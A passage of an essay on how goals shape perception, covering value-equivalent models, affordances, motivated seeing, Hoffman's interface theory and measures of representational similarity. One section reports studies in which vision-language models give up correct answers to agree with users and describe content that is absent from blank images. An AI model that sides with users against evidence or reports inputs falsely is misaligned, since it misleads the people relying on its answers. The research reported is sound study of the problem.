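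T<sub>π</sub>v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

The new value of situation s is the expected reward for the next action A, plus the expected value of the next situation S′, discounted by γ. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

Imagine that a conveyor belt brings one fruit at a time and that a model has only to predict the next one.

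| Next fruit | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy red | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Light red | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Heavy green | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Light green | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Any red | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any heavy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

For a function that gives 1 to red fruit and 0 to green, both models work as well as the true probabilities. If the machine also has to lift the fruit, we add a function that gives 1 to heavy fruit and 0 to light, which rules out model A. A third function that gives 1 only to heavy red fruit also rules out model B, leaving only the true probabilities.

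Grimm and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Enlarging the set of policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and a true model survives every enlargement. They also show how fast the set can shrink. With |S| situations, |A| actions, m sufficiently different policies and k independent functions, and with the rewards already known, the dimension of the set is at most

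|S| (|S||A| − mk)

For four kinds of fruit, two actions and two policies, this bound is 24 with one function, 16 with two and 0 with four. The conveyor belt needed only three functions because probabilities must add up to 1. So the fewer purposes a machine has, the more ways it can describe the world and still serve them. A machine with enough different purposes would need a complete description, which is close to what Marr expected of human vision.

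The claim that selection is harmless needs qualifying. Suppose a machine must treat colour and weight as unrelated. Model B is then the best overall fit to the belt, but it puts the chance of a heavy red fruit at 0.30 instead of the actual 0.40. If the machine needs only heavy red fruit, it would do better with a model that sets the chance of red at 0.8 and the chance of heavy at 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting the data as well as possible can miss a model that would have been exactly right for the task.

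But the tailored model greatly overstates how much of the fruit is red, putting it at 80% when the true figure is 50%. The picker that ignores weight only lacks information about weight, whereas this model contains false information about colour. The error does no harm as long as nobody relies on it, and the machine's task would never reveal it. A designer who wants selection without distortion therefore has to keep track of which questions a model can be used to answer.

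### What an object offers, and where to look

Some properties that matter for a goal involve the perceiver's body. The psychologist James Gibson called them affordances in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). An affordance is what something offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface affords standing if it is level, wide and firm enough for the animal. A pond's surface supports a water strider but not a horse.

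Affordances depend on the perceiver, but they can still be measured. In 1984, William Warren asked short and tall men which steps they could climb without using their hands. Both groups put the limit at about 0.88 times their leg length, which is 70 centimetres for a man with 80-centimetre legs and 84 centimetres for one with 95-centimetre legs. The men gave different answers about the same steps, but each answer could be wrong, and a man could check his by trying to climb the step.

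Gibson insisted that an affordance exists regardless of the observer's needs. A postbox affords posting a letter even to someone who has no letter, although that person may walk past without noticing it. In his view, needs affect which affordances an animal perceives and abilities affect which ones exist for it, but neither makes the postbox look like something else. Gibson also denied that perceivers have to infer affordances through the kind of process Helmholtz described, but his definition of an affordance doesn't depend on that.

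Goals also determine which evidence a perceiver collects. In the 1960s Alfred Yarbus recorded a viewer's eye movements over a painting of a man walking into a family's living room. The viewer looked mostly at the faces when asked how old the people were, but spent more time on the clothes and furniture when asked how well off the family was. The corresponding approach in computer vision is active vision, in which a program controls the camera. *Active Vision* (Aloimonos et al., 1988) showed that several problems with no unique solution for a still observer have one for an observer who moves in a known way.

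Active vision makes percepts more dependent on goals but also easier to correct. A robot that has to determine whether a strip is a step can lower its camera until the edge shows. Another robot that only has to follow the strip may never need to. The two will end up with different evidence, but each has looked where it could find the information its task requires.

### When selection misleads

In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count the passes between basketball players. About half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Their goal directed their attention to the ball and the players, so they could miss the gorilla and still count accurately. They were wrong only if they concluded that nobody else had been there. More generally, a perceiver that attends selectively makes a mistake when it assumes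 that whatever it didn't notice was absent.

A harder case arises when the perceiver prefers one answer. Suppose a fruit-picking robot that prefers to report red examines a mottled fruit on which each patch is equally likely to be red or green. If the first patch is red, the robot stops and reports a red fruit. If the patch is green, it looks at another, up to four in all. It will report red 15 times out of 16, even though it sees every patch correctly. If it always stopped after one patch, it would report red half the time.

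People do something similar. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) paid participants to judge correctly whether they were in a situation that brought mostly rewards or one that brought mostly losses. Although participants could not change which situation they were in, they stopped gathering evidence earlier when it pointed to the better one, and a smaller share of the evidence had to support that conclusion before they accepted it.

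These cases restrict the claim about selection. A perceiver may choose where to look based on its question, but not on which answer it would like. A preference for one answer can spoil the change test just by affecting which evidence is chosen, even if each observation is unaltered. The picker could correct its percept by also counting the green patches, because it would then know how many looks it took to find a red one.

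Unequal costs may look like another exception. Suppose a ripe fruit is worth 3 points, an unripe one costs 1, and the picker puts the chance that a certain fruit is ripe at 40%. Picking it earns 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points on average, so the robot should pick a fruit that is probably unripe. It has not misperceived anything, since its estimate is still 40%. It would go wrong if it then recorded the fruit as ripe and used the record to learn what ripe fruit looks like. (Whether evolution or training might favour misperception itself is a separate question.)

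### Do people see what they want to see?

In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman asked ten-year-olds to adjust a spot of light until it was the size of a coin. The children made the spot too large, and poor children overshot more than rich ones. Children who matched the spot to cardboard discs did not make it too large. Bruner and Goodman took this to show that value and need affect how big a thing looks. Two years later, Launor Carter and Kermit Schooler found no reliable difference between rich and poor children when the coins were in front of them, but did find one when the children judged the coins from memory.

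Emily Balcetis and David Dunning revived the idea in 2006 with *See What You Want to See*. In one experiment, participants saw a picture that could be either a donkey or a seal. The animal would decide whether they got something pleasant or unpleasant to eat. For some, a farm animal meant the pleasant food, and for others a sea creature did. Most people reported the animal they had reason to hope for. Because participants might simply have claimed to see that animal, Balcetis and Dunning also used less direct measures, such as where people's eyes went first.

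Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed experiments of this kind in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016) and repeatedly found the same few flaws. Participants may change their judgments even though what they see stays the same, or they may guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. For example, people who wear a heavy backpack tend to say that a hill is steeper. When Frank Durgin and colleagues gave them an unrelated reason for wearing the backpack, the effect disappeared.

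Firestone and Scholl also tested the finding that people who hold a wide rod tend to judge a doorway-like gap to be narrower. If the rod really made gaps look narrower, it should do the same to a second gap that people adjust to match the first, and the two effects should cancel out. They didn't cancel, so the rod must have affected something other than how the gaps looked. Firestone and Scholl accept that attention changes what people see by selecting the input to vision, much as turning one's head does, but they reject the claim that perception itself is distorted.

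In 2019 psychologists at Stanford and two other American universities tried to separate biased seeing from biased reporting. Thirty people lay in a brain scanner and judged whether blended pictures contained more of a face or more of a landscape or building. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet on which it would be. Participants won 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 if it was wrong, whatever they answered, and earned another 10 cents for a correct answer. They would have earned the most by ignoring the bets, but they leaned towards the answer their teammate had bet on, and those with the strongest bias earned the least.

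The researchers then fitted a model in which evidence builds up over time until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each answer. A person who is merely readier to say "face" starts closer to the "face" threshold, while evidence builds up faster towards it in a person who sees more of a face. The model fitted the answers and reaction times best when the bets affected both the starting point and the speed. A faster build-up towards "face" could still reflect a readiness to say "face" that grows during the trial, rather than a change in seeing. But activity in the brain's visual areas also shifted towards the category that people hoped for. This shift was modest on average and clearest in the people with the most biased answers. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, a review of such work, likewise concludes that motivation biases both perception and action.

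Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, reach the opposite conclusion. Twenty people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which was faster. Some earned 10 cents for correctly answering "first" and 1 cent for correctly answering "second"; for the rest, the rewards were reversed. Their answers shifted towards the better-paid option, but their eye movements, which usually follow perceived speed, did not.

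The payments may explain the shift in answers without wishful seeing or dishonesty. If one answer pays 10 cents when correct and the other pays 1 cent, a person earns more on average by giving the first whenever its chance of being right is above 1 in 11. So when two dots looked about equally fast, the higher-paying answer was a sensible bet.

In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues asked 60 people to find digits hidden in noise at two places, one of which usually offered larger rewards. People looked slightly closer to the more valuable place. They were also a little better at spotting digits there, but this difference was borderline and disappeared once the researchers accounted for where each person had looked.

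Wolf and colleagues then studied ambiguous pictures, including the donkey and seal. People's gaze moved about a third of a second before what they saw switched. Making people look at a particular spot changed what they saw in blended pictures and in most of the drawings, though not reliably for the donkey and seal. These last experiments did not reward people for seeing one thing or the other, so they show that wishes could have worked through gaze in the earlier studies, but not that they did.

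The human evidence therefore suggests that goals influence where people look and what they say, but leaves open whether goals also change how the brain interprets a fixed input. An influence that works through gaze can still be a bias. Someone who keeps looking at the seal's nose because seeing a seal would get them dessert is selecting evidence to suit an answer.

### Whether a wish weakens the evidence of the senses

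If wishful seeing occurs, should the person believe what they see? In *How is wishful seeing like wishful thinking?*, Susanna Siegel imagines that Jill wants Jack to be happy, and so his neutral face looks happy to her. It seems reasonable for Jill to believe her eyes. Yet it would be odd if an experience produced by her own wish could give her evidence that he is happy.

Siegel argues that an experience can lose some of its power to justify belief because of how it arose. Her argument starts from wishful thinking, which can make a belief ill-founded, so that it gives less support to further beliefs. She holds that wishful seeing is also possible and can do the same to experiences. Siegel (2018) applies "hijacked" more broadly to experiences in which a person's prior outlook gets too much weight and the perceptual input too little. The description would also fit the models that counted four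 legs on a five-legged dog, if they had experiences.

Siegel accepts some influences of desire on perception. A person who wants to see Jack finish a race may stand by the finishing line, and the resulting experience is as good as any other. But in another version of her example, Jill fails to see Jack's furrowed brow and slumped shoulders because she concentrates on his bouncy step. Siegel counts this as wishful seeing too, even though nothing Jill sees is false. The picker has the same fault when it stops at the first red patch.

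Robert Long (2018), in *How wishful seeing is not like wishful thinking*, disputes the inference from irrational beliefs to irrational experiences. If wishful thinking is irrational because the thinker lacks adequate evidence, he argues, wishful seeing can't share that fault, because people don't form experiences in response to evidence. If it is irrational simply because a desire influenced the belief, Long thinks the explanation fails even for thinking, since such influence isn't enough to make a belief irrational. In an example Siegel herself gives, a scientist may investigate a hypothesis because she hopes it is true, and end up believing it on strong evidence.

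Bayes' rule can settle part of the dispute. Suppose Jack is as likely to be happy as not, and always looks happy when he is. When he is not, he still looks happy to an impartial observer 1 time in 20. A happy look raises the observer's probability that he is happy from 50% to 95%. If Jill's wish makes him look happy to her half the time when he is not, the same look should raise her probability only to 67%. If he looks happy to her whether or not he is, her experience fails the change test and her probability should stay at 50%.

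So an outsider who knows about Jill's wish should discount what she sees. This supports Siegel's conclusion about how much the experience is worth as evidence, without assuming that experiences can be irrational. Whether Jill is being unreasonable is a separate question, since she may not know that her wish has this effect. An engineer can measure how often a robot's percept is wrong when its goal favours a certain answer without settling that question.

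### Models that agree with the user

A vision-language model has no stake in Jack's happiness, but its training may reward answers that users like. This can lead it to side with the user against the evidence, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They collected questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs of people, and kept only those that a model had answered correctly on its own. Then they had a user suggest a wrong answer. The user either just stated it or also claimed to believe it, to be certain of it, to have expert authority, or to have other people's agreement.

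| Model | Switched to the wrong answer after a bare statement | Average over all five kinds of pressure | Same average, when the model had already answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79% | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 40% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 60% | 54% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 53% | 37% | 11% |

A model is sometimes right to give way to a user, because what the user says is evidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions disagrees. The odds for the model's answer fall from 7:3 to 7:12, so it should change its mind. A model that weighed testimony this way should give more weight to an expert than to someone who merely asserts an answer. But Islam and colleagues found the reverse on average. In a single exchange, bare statements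 succeeded 58% of the time and claims of authority 45%.

The most striking result came from the pathology questions. When the user objected to its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 yielded to the user in its written reasoning in 96% of cases. But these were yes-or-no questions, and without any pressure the five models had got only 53% to 66% of them right. Many of the answers that Islam and colleagues kept may therefore have been lucky guesses, and a model that drops a guess is not giving up something it saw.

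The question of whether a model sees something different or only reports it differently also arises here. On the clocks, the first error in the written reasoning was most often in the description of the image, as if the user's claim had changed what the model saw. Islam and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, and no model contributed more than 17 clocks. In a further test, they took questions on which a model had given in to every kind of pressure and replaced its reasoning with what it had written without pressure, while keeping the image and the user's claim. In the mathematical problems, 79% of the answers became correct again, so those wrong answers mostly depended on the altered reasoning. In the pathology questions, only 31% of the answers became correct again.

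Written reasoning is still a kind of report, and a model may register more than it writes. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced pictures with black images and asked nine open models questions about them. A simple classifier could use the models' internal states to tell black images from real ones at least 99% of the time. Yet in 28% of 9,000 cases, a model showed signs of registering the blank and of depending on the image, but described something that wasn't there. In 48%, it properly declined to answer.

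As Hong and Quan make clear, this experiment is not evidence that the models wanted to please anyone, because nobody was pressing them. It does show that a model can register the input and still report it falsely. Pixtral-12B gave a made-up answer in 72% of cases, whereas the Qwen3-VL models declined in 93% to 98%, so the fault does not seem to be built into this type of system.

Rabby and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, found a similar weakness in moral judgements about pictures when a user objected without offering new evidence. Asking models to reason step by step from what the image showed cut how often they gave way from 61% to about 2% on one of two tests. But resistance has a drawback, because the models that corrected more of their mistakes after an objection also made more new ones. Some of the more accurate models also recovered poorly once an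 objection had misled them.

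## Whether useful perception has to be accurate

A perceiver that sees what it hopes to see will eventually come to harm, which is a reason to expect evolution to favour accurate perception. Marr thought evolution had made human vision accurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators argue instead that evolution favours useful percepts over true ones, and that the two seldom coincide.

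Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon lets someone open or delete a file, but the file isn't blue or rectangular, and showing the computer's circuits on the screen would only make it harder to use. According to his interface theory of perception, physical objects are icons and space-time is the desktop. In *Objects of consciousness* (2014), Hoffman and Chetan Prakash accept that something in the world triggers the percept of a lion, but they think it almost certainly doesn't resemble a lion. In his answer to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman wrote that we must take our perceptions seriously but not literally. He still advises people to avoid cliffs and snakes.

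### An animal with two percepts

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an imaginary creature that sees only two shades of grey. A numerical version shows how much depends on the creature's needs. Suppose pools contain 0 to 100 units of salt, every amount is equally common, and an animal's eggs do best at 50 units. A pool earns the animal 100 points, minus one for each unit above or below 50.

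One animal sees each pool as low (under 50 units) or high, while another sees each pool as good (25 to 75 units) or bad. Each animal has learned the average score for each of its percepts and chooses between two randomly drawn pools.

| | Best amount is 50 | Best amount is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of low pools | 75 | 35 |
| Average score of high pools | 75 | 83 |
| Average score of "bad" pools | 62.5 | 58 |
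| Average score of "good" pools | 87.5 | 60 |
| Low/high animal, choosing between two pools | 75 | 71 |
| Good/bad animal, choosing between two pools | 81.3 | 59.5 |

When 50 units is best for breeding, telling low from high is useless, because both kinds of pool average 75 points. The good/bad animal does better. If the animals also feed at these pools, and 90 units is best for feeding, the low/high animal can go to high pools. The good/bad animal still groups a pool of 80 units with one of 10, so when feeding it scores barely more than the 59 points it would get by choosing at random. If both animals breed and feed equally often, the low/high animal averages 73 points and the good/bad animal about 70.

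*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* calls a percept veridical if it preserves the structure of the world, which for amounts means their order. The low/high percepts preserve that order, but the good/bad percepts don't, because "bad" covers both ends of the scale. A percept can be non-veridical in this sense without being false, since a pool that looks good does contain between 25 and 75 units. Like the robot that sorted fruit only by colour, the animal has selected one distinction, the one that matters for its eggs, without distorting anything.

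Evolution can favour distorted perception too. In the simulations in *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), agents evolved to misperceive the payoffs of their interactions, which led them to cooperate in less competitive environments. An agent that suddenly saw the payoffs correctly could have gained in the short term by exploiting its neighbours.

### What "fitness beats truth" proves

The theorem that made the theory well known compares two ways of choosing. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, give both strategies the same senses, the same prior probabilities and the same payoffs. The Truth strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each signal, and then picks the signal whose most probable state pays best. The Fitness-only strategy averages the payoffs over every state that might lie behind a signal:

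F(x) = Σ<sub>w</sub> f(w) P(w | x)

Here f(w) is the payoff in state w, and P(w | x) is the probability of that state given signal x. The example has three foods and two signals.

| Food | Share of all food | Payoff | Chance of signal A | Chance of signal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Signal A most probably comes from food 2, which is worth 4 points, and signal B from food 3, which is worth 3. The Truth strategy compares these two values and chooses A, which brings 5 points on average. The Fitness-only strategy chooses B, which brings 6.6 on average because one time in five it comes from the food worth 20.

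By definition, Fitness-only's first choice never has a lower average payoff than Truth's. The theorem adds an estimate of how often this matters. With n possible percepts, and across all possible payoffs and priors, the chance that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least

(n − 3) / (n − 1)

This minimum is one half for five percepts and 98% for 101, but it guarantees nothing for two or three, as with the animals at the pools. The proof assumes that payoffs and probabilities are unrelated when it puts the chance that both strategies favour the same percept at 2/(n − 1). Where similar states have similar payoffs, the payoff of the most probable state will usually be close to the average, so the strategies can agree far more often.

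Both strategies have the same senses, so the theorem doesn't show that inaccurate senses beat accurate ones. Fitness-only also needs information about the world, because it uses the probability of each food to calculate 6.6. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes this as a case where fitness needs truth, though it allows that an animal may sometimes use a shortcut instead. Truth loses because it acts on a single best guess and ignores the other possibilities. The fruit-picking robot avoided that mistake when it picked a fruit that was probably unripe, and it didn't have to misperceive the fruit to do so.

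### Do payoffs follow the structure of the world?

Most of Hoffman's critics accept his starting claim that natural selection rewards only fitness. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) even calls the basic result circular, since evolution favours whatever improves fitness. Hoffman therefore needs further premises to reach his conclusion about reality.

The next premise is that payoffs seldom share the structure of the world. Oxygen is a good example, because both too little and too much of it can kill a person. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* supports the premise with a count. If there are n amounts of something and m levels of payoff, then

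mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ

payoff functions reach the top level somewhere. For ten amounts and ten levels, this comes to about 6.5 billion functions, of which fewer than 100,000 preserve the order of the amounts. The share approaches zero as the numbers grow. The paper proves similar results for three other structures, including those involved in rotating and rearranging objects.

The count gives a payoff function that jumps at random the same weight as a smooth one. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, point out that if neighbouring amounts had unrelated payoffs, perceiving amounts would be useless. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* replies that equal weighting is the unbiased choice, and that anyone who prefers another must show why natural selection requires it. But there is a good reason to prefer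 smooth functions, since one more unit of salt rarely makes much difference to an egg. Still, the objection discredits the count more than the premise, because a smooth payoff can peak in the middle, as it does for oxygen.

Percepts may be at least nearly accurate if many payoff functions nearly preserve the world's structure. Hoffman's group replies that such functions will also nearly preserve countless structures that aren't in the world, so selection wouldn't favour the real one in particular. This is a fair reply for an animal with a single payoff function. But if an animal has several, such as one that both breeds and feeds at the pools, all its payoffs have the order of the amounts in common.

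### How many percepts, and how many goals

The argument also assumes that an animal has too few percepts to register both order and quality. If the low/high animal had four percepts, it could divide the scale into quarters and learn that the middle two suit its eggs. It would then average 81.3 points, the same as the good/bad animal, and could still tell high from low. An animal that used all four percepts to grade quality would average 82.8. The advantage of ignoring order would fall from 6.3 points to about 1.6.

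Extra percepts require more resources. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) models an organism's fitness as depending on both its errors and the resources needed to avoid them. As processing becomes more efficient, finer distinctions become worthwhile, but the paper predicts that organisms in increasingly complex environments will stop at the threshold between low- and high-fidelity perception. So the limit on percepts is realistic, even if a limit of two is extreme.

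Berke and colleagues tested the assumption of a single goal by evolving simulated perceivers. A resource came in eleven amounts, and each perceiver saw every amount as either red or green, using the same colour scheme for every task. It knew the payoffs of its current task and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff. None of the payoffs simply rose or fell with the amount. Perceivers that earned more had more offspring, whose colour schemes occasionally mutated.

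| Tasks | Runs in which an order-preserving colour scheme became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |
| 2, almost identical | about 10% |
| 2, about half overlapping | 91% |
| 2, very different | 100% |

Two tasks are enough if they differ, as they do for the animals at the pools. Grimm and colleagues' result about planning models follows the same pattern. Berke and colleagues conclude that humans, who have many different goals, perceive the world as it is. This conclusion goes further than the simulations, in which the typical winner saw the lower half of the scale in one colour and the upper half in the other. The simulations show that changing goals can favour a percept that preserves order, but not that the percept captures everything about the resource. They also assume that there is an order to preserve.

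Hoffman could reply that percepts change with the goal. An animal that saw good and bad pools while breeding and low and high pools while feeding would average about 76 points, more than either of the others. Berke and colleagues answer that goals cannot change human vision in this way, though they acknowledge that this claim is controversial. But even the experiments that seem to show wishful seeing found modest shifts rather than a new set of percepts for each goal.

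An animal may also need accurate percepts because it combines them with other information. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Manolo Martínez first rebuilds Hoffman's model with four percepts and a payoff that peaks in the middle. The best order-preserving perceiver earns an average payoff of 0.48, while the best interface perceiver earns 0.67. The order-preserving perceiver does worse partly because, in the model, it must always choose the highest-ranked percept available.

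Martínez then adapts the model to bark beetles, which choose a tree by its odour and bark colour. In his version, a weak odour is best on dark bark and a strong odour on light bark. A beetle that perceives odours by how good they would be on light bark scores 0.40, because it does badly on dark trees. Perceiving them by how good they are across both kinds of bark raises this to 0.44. A beetle that perceives the strength of the odour, and uses bark colour to decide which strength to prefer, scores 0.66. The interface does better only when the two best odours are close together, so that bark colour hardly matters. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, likewise find that apparently useless information can raise fitness up to a point in a changing environment.

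Hoffman's group has addressed changing needs, but its replies don't answer these results. According to Berke and colleagues, Hoffman and Singh (2012) saw no principled reason why more payoff functions should lead to veridical percepts, and left the question open for future models. Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem survives changing payoffs because both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment. This holds for two strategies that recalculate each time with the same senses, but it doesn't help an animal whose senses have already merged the pools it now needs to tell apart. Hoffman and his collaborators continue to defend the theory in two later papers, *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023) and *Interfacing consciousness* (2024). The 2024 paper repeats that payoffs generally don't share the world's structure, and concludes that the probability that an apple really exists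 where someone sees one is almost certainly zero.

For the general-purpose machines that Wang and Hammer have in mind, the results on changing goals matter more than the original theorem. A machine with one permanent job could make do with "good" and "bad". (Whether many tasks would also make different machines perceive alike is a further question.)

### Whether the argument undermines its own evidence

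If perception hides reality, the argument for interface theory seems to lose its own evidence, because people learned about oxygen, beetles and natural selection by perceiving things. *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, published by the Psychonomic Society, concludes that the theory contradicts itself.

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* replies that the argument needs only the abstract core of evolution (variation, selection and retention) and makes no assumptions about DNA or organisms. This defends the mathematics, but showing that human perception evolved under payoffs of the relevant kind requires studying actual organisms.

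The argument might work better as a reduction to absurdity. The published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) states the result conditionally, assuming that perception involves inference to states of the objective world. Hoffman could accept ordinary science for the sake of argument and show that it implies that perception isn't accurate. But a contradiction shows only that at least one assumption is false, not which one. The assumption that each animal has one fixed goal seems more likely to be false than the assumption that apples exist.

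Hoffman also needs to show that if percepts don't preserve this structure, they resemble nothing. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, accepts that perception is an interface but argues that percepts can still be true of relations between things, and that evolution should favour such percepts. If someone sorts the icons on a desktop by file size, for example, their order on the screen matches a real order among the files, even though no icon looks like a file.

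### What an icon can get wrong

Hoffman's favourite example is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with a kind of beer bottle that is shiny and brown, like the females. He takes this to show that the beetle relies on a rule of thumb that worked until beer bottles appeared. Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, thinks the case against veridical perception rests on misunderstandings. According to Martínez, Cohen suggests that the beetle may correctly perceive a shiny brown surface. We have to know what the percept stands for before we can call it wrong, as with the upside-down thermometer.

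Hoffman's answer to this makes it harder to say what would count as an error. In a rejoinder to Cohen, published in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he describes percepts as good-enough solutions to the problem of outcompeting others, and denies that they accurately represent the world or its payoffs. But if a percept leads an animal to expect a mate and the animal finds glass, the expectation was wrong, whatever the percept resembles. Wang and Sutton allow for this kind of error, and it is enough for the error test.

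Interface percepts can pass the other tests too. A pool that looked good will look bad if its salt rises from 50 units to 90. It will look the same if its salt rises from 30 to 70, but the percept is about the pool's value for the eggs, which hasn't changed. Differences between species have explanations as well. Eucalyptus leaves are food for a koala and poison for a person, so the two have reason to perceive them differently. Passing the correction test depends on whether the perceiver can learn. A beetle that cannot learn to tell bottles from females fails it, but a person who mistakes a bottle for a beetle can pick it up and discover the mistake.

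## When two perceivers perceive alike

Two people look at one of the jewel beetle's beer bottles and both call it a bottle, but the brain activity behind their answers may differ. They may also disagree about whether the bottle looks more like a beetle or a jar. Its brown may look different to each of them in a way neither can put into words.

Two perceivers might share four things. They have the same code if the same input puts them into the same internal state, which for two networks means the same vector. They have the same structure if both place the same things near each other and the same things far apart. They have the same behaviour if they respond to every input in the same way. They have the same felt quality if what it is like to perceive a thing is the same for both, which assumes that perceiving is like something for both.

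Two perceivers with the same code must also have the same structure, since the distances between vectors follow from the vectors. They can still behave differently, because one robot may use its fruit vectors to pick the red fruit while another uses identical vectors to pick the green.

Having the same structure doesn't guarantee either of the other two. Rotating the lemon and lime vectors kept their structure but moved the lemon vector close to where the lime vector had been. If the next stage were unchanged, the network would now classify a lemon as a lime.

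Behaviour and felt quality are harder, and most of the disputes are about them.

### Measuring structure

Comparing two networks' vectors entry by entry reveals little about how the networks perceive. Two training runs of the same program on the same data will usually produce vectors for "cat" that point in different directions, because each run starts from random numbers. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, conclude that a vector carries information only through its relations to the other vectors. Most measures of representational similarity therefore compare these relations.

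Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed to compare brains with models, starts with a fixed set of items. The researcher measures how similar each pair of items is in each system's representations, then correlates the two lists of similarities. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. It is 1 if both systems rank the pairs identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

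Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products. In its simplest form, the researcher shifts each system's vectors so that they average zero, then takes the dot product of every item with every item. If K<sub>ij</sub> is the result for items i and j in one system, and L<sub>ij</sub> the result in the other,

CKA = Σ K<sub>ij</sub>L<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ K<sub>ij</sub>² × Σ L<sub>ij</sub>²)

where the sums run over all i and j. The score is 1 if one table of dot products is just a scaled copy of the other.

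The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are closest to each other in each system. For each item, it compares the k nearest neighbours in each system and finds the share that the two systems have in common. The score is the average of these shares. The example below uses five fruits and k = 2.

| Fruit | Position in A | Two nearest in A | Position in B | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
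|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | (0, 0) | lime, orange | (0, 0) | lime, orange | 1 |
| Lime | (1, 0) | lemon, orange | (0, 1) | lemon, orange | 1 |
| Orange | (0, 2) | lemon, lime | (3, 0) | tomato, lemon | 0.5 |
| Tomato | (4, 2) | cherry, lime | (4, 1) | orange, cherry | 0.5 |
| Cherry | (5, 0) | tomato, lime | (7, 0) | tomato, orange | 0.5 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.70. This is only 0.20 above the 0.50 that two systems would average if they chose each fruit's two neighbours at random from the other four.

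Rotating B by 90 degrees moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x). The tomato moves to (−1, 4) and the cherry to (0, 7). The distance between them is still 3.16, because √(3² + 1²) = √(1² + 3²). The other nine distances also stay the same, so each fruit has the same neighbours as before and the score is still 0.70.

Model stitching compares the structure of two networks' representations by testing whether one network can use the other's. A researcher joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a simple new layer, and trains only that layer. If the joined network does its task nearly as well as the originals, the early layers supply the information the later layers need, in a form that a simple adjustment can make usable.

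### What the measures leave out

Two altered copies of system A show how much the measures' results can differ. In one, the tomato and the cherry move 100 units to the right. In the other, every point's second coordinate is ten times as large.

| Compared with A | Neighbour score | Spearman's correlation of distances | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, rotated or not | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| A with the red fruit moved 100 units | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
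| A with the second coordinate multiplied by ten | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Moving the red fruit widens the gap between the tomato and the lime from 3.6 units to 103. The neighbour score doesn't change because each fruit keeps its neighbours, and the rank correlation doesn't change because the ten distances keep their order. CKA changes only slightly because it depends mostly on the largest differences, and the split between citrus and red fruit was already the largest in A.

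In the stretched copy, the neighbour score falls to what chance would give. Yet a stitching layer could undo the stretch exactly, by dividing the second coordinate by ten, so stitching would count the two systems as the same. Which verdict is right depends on the purpose. The stretched copy has lost no information, but a program that judged fruit by distance would now put the lemon closer to the cherry than to the orange. (Researchers have also found faults in how these measures behave on real networks, which matter for the evidence on convergence.)

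*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to argue that none of the measures can determine what a state represents. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain internal state, but a horse in poor light causes it too. The state could be taken to mean "dog", in which case the horse produces a mistake, or "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case there is no mistake. Both interpretations fit the same correlations.

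Landau and Keren look for the answer in what the rest of the system does with the state. If the state makes a robot throw a ball and wait for the animal to fetch it, there is good reason to call the state a mistake when the animal is a horse. The error test requires an answer of this kind, which a similarity score cannot provide, because two systems could have a perfect score and still differ in what their states stand for.

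### The same picture from unlike networks

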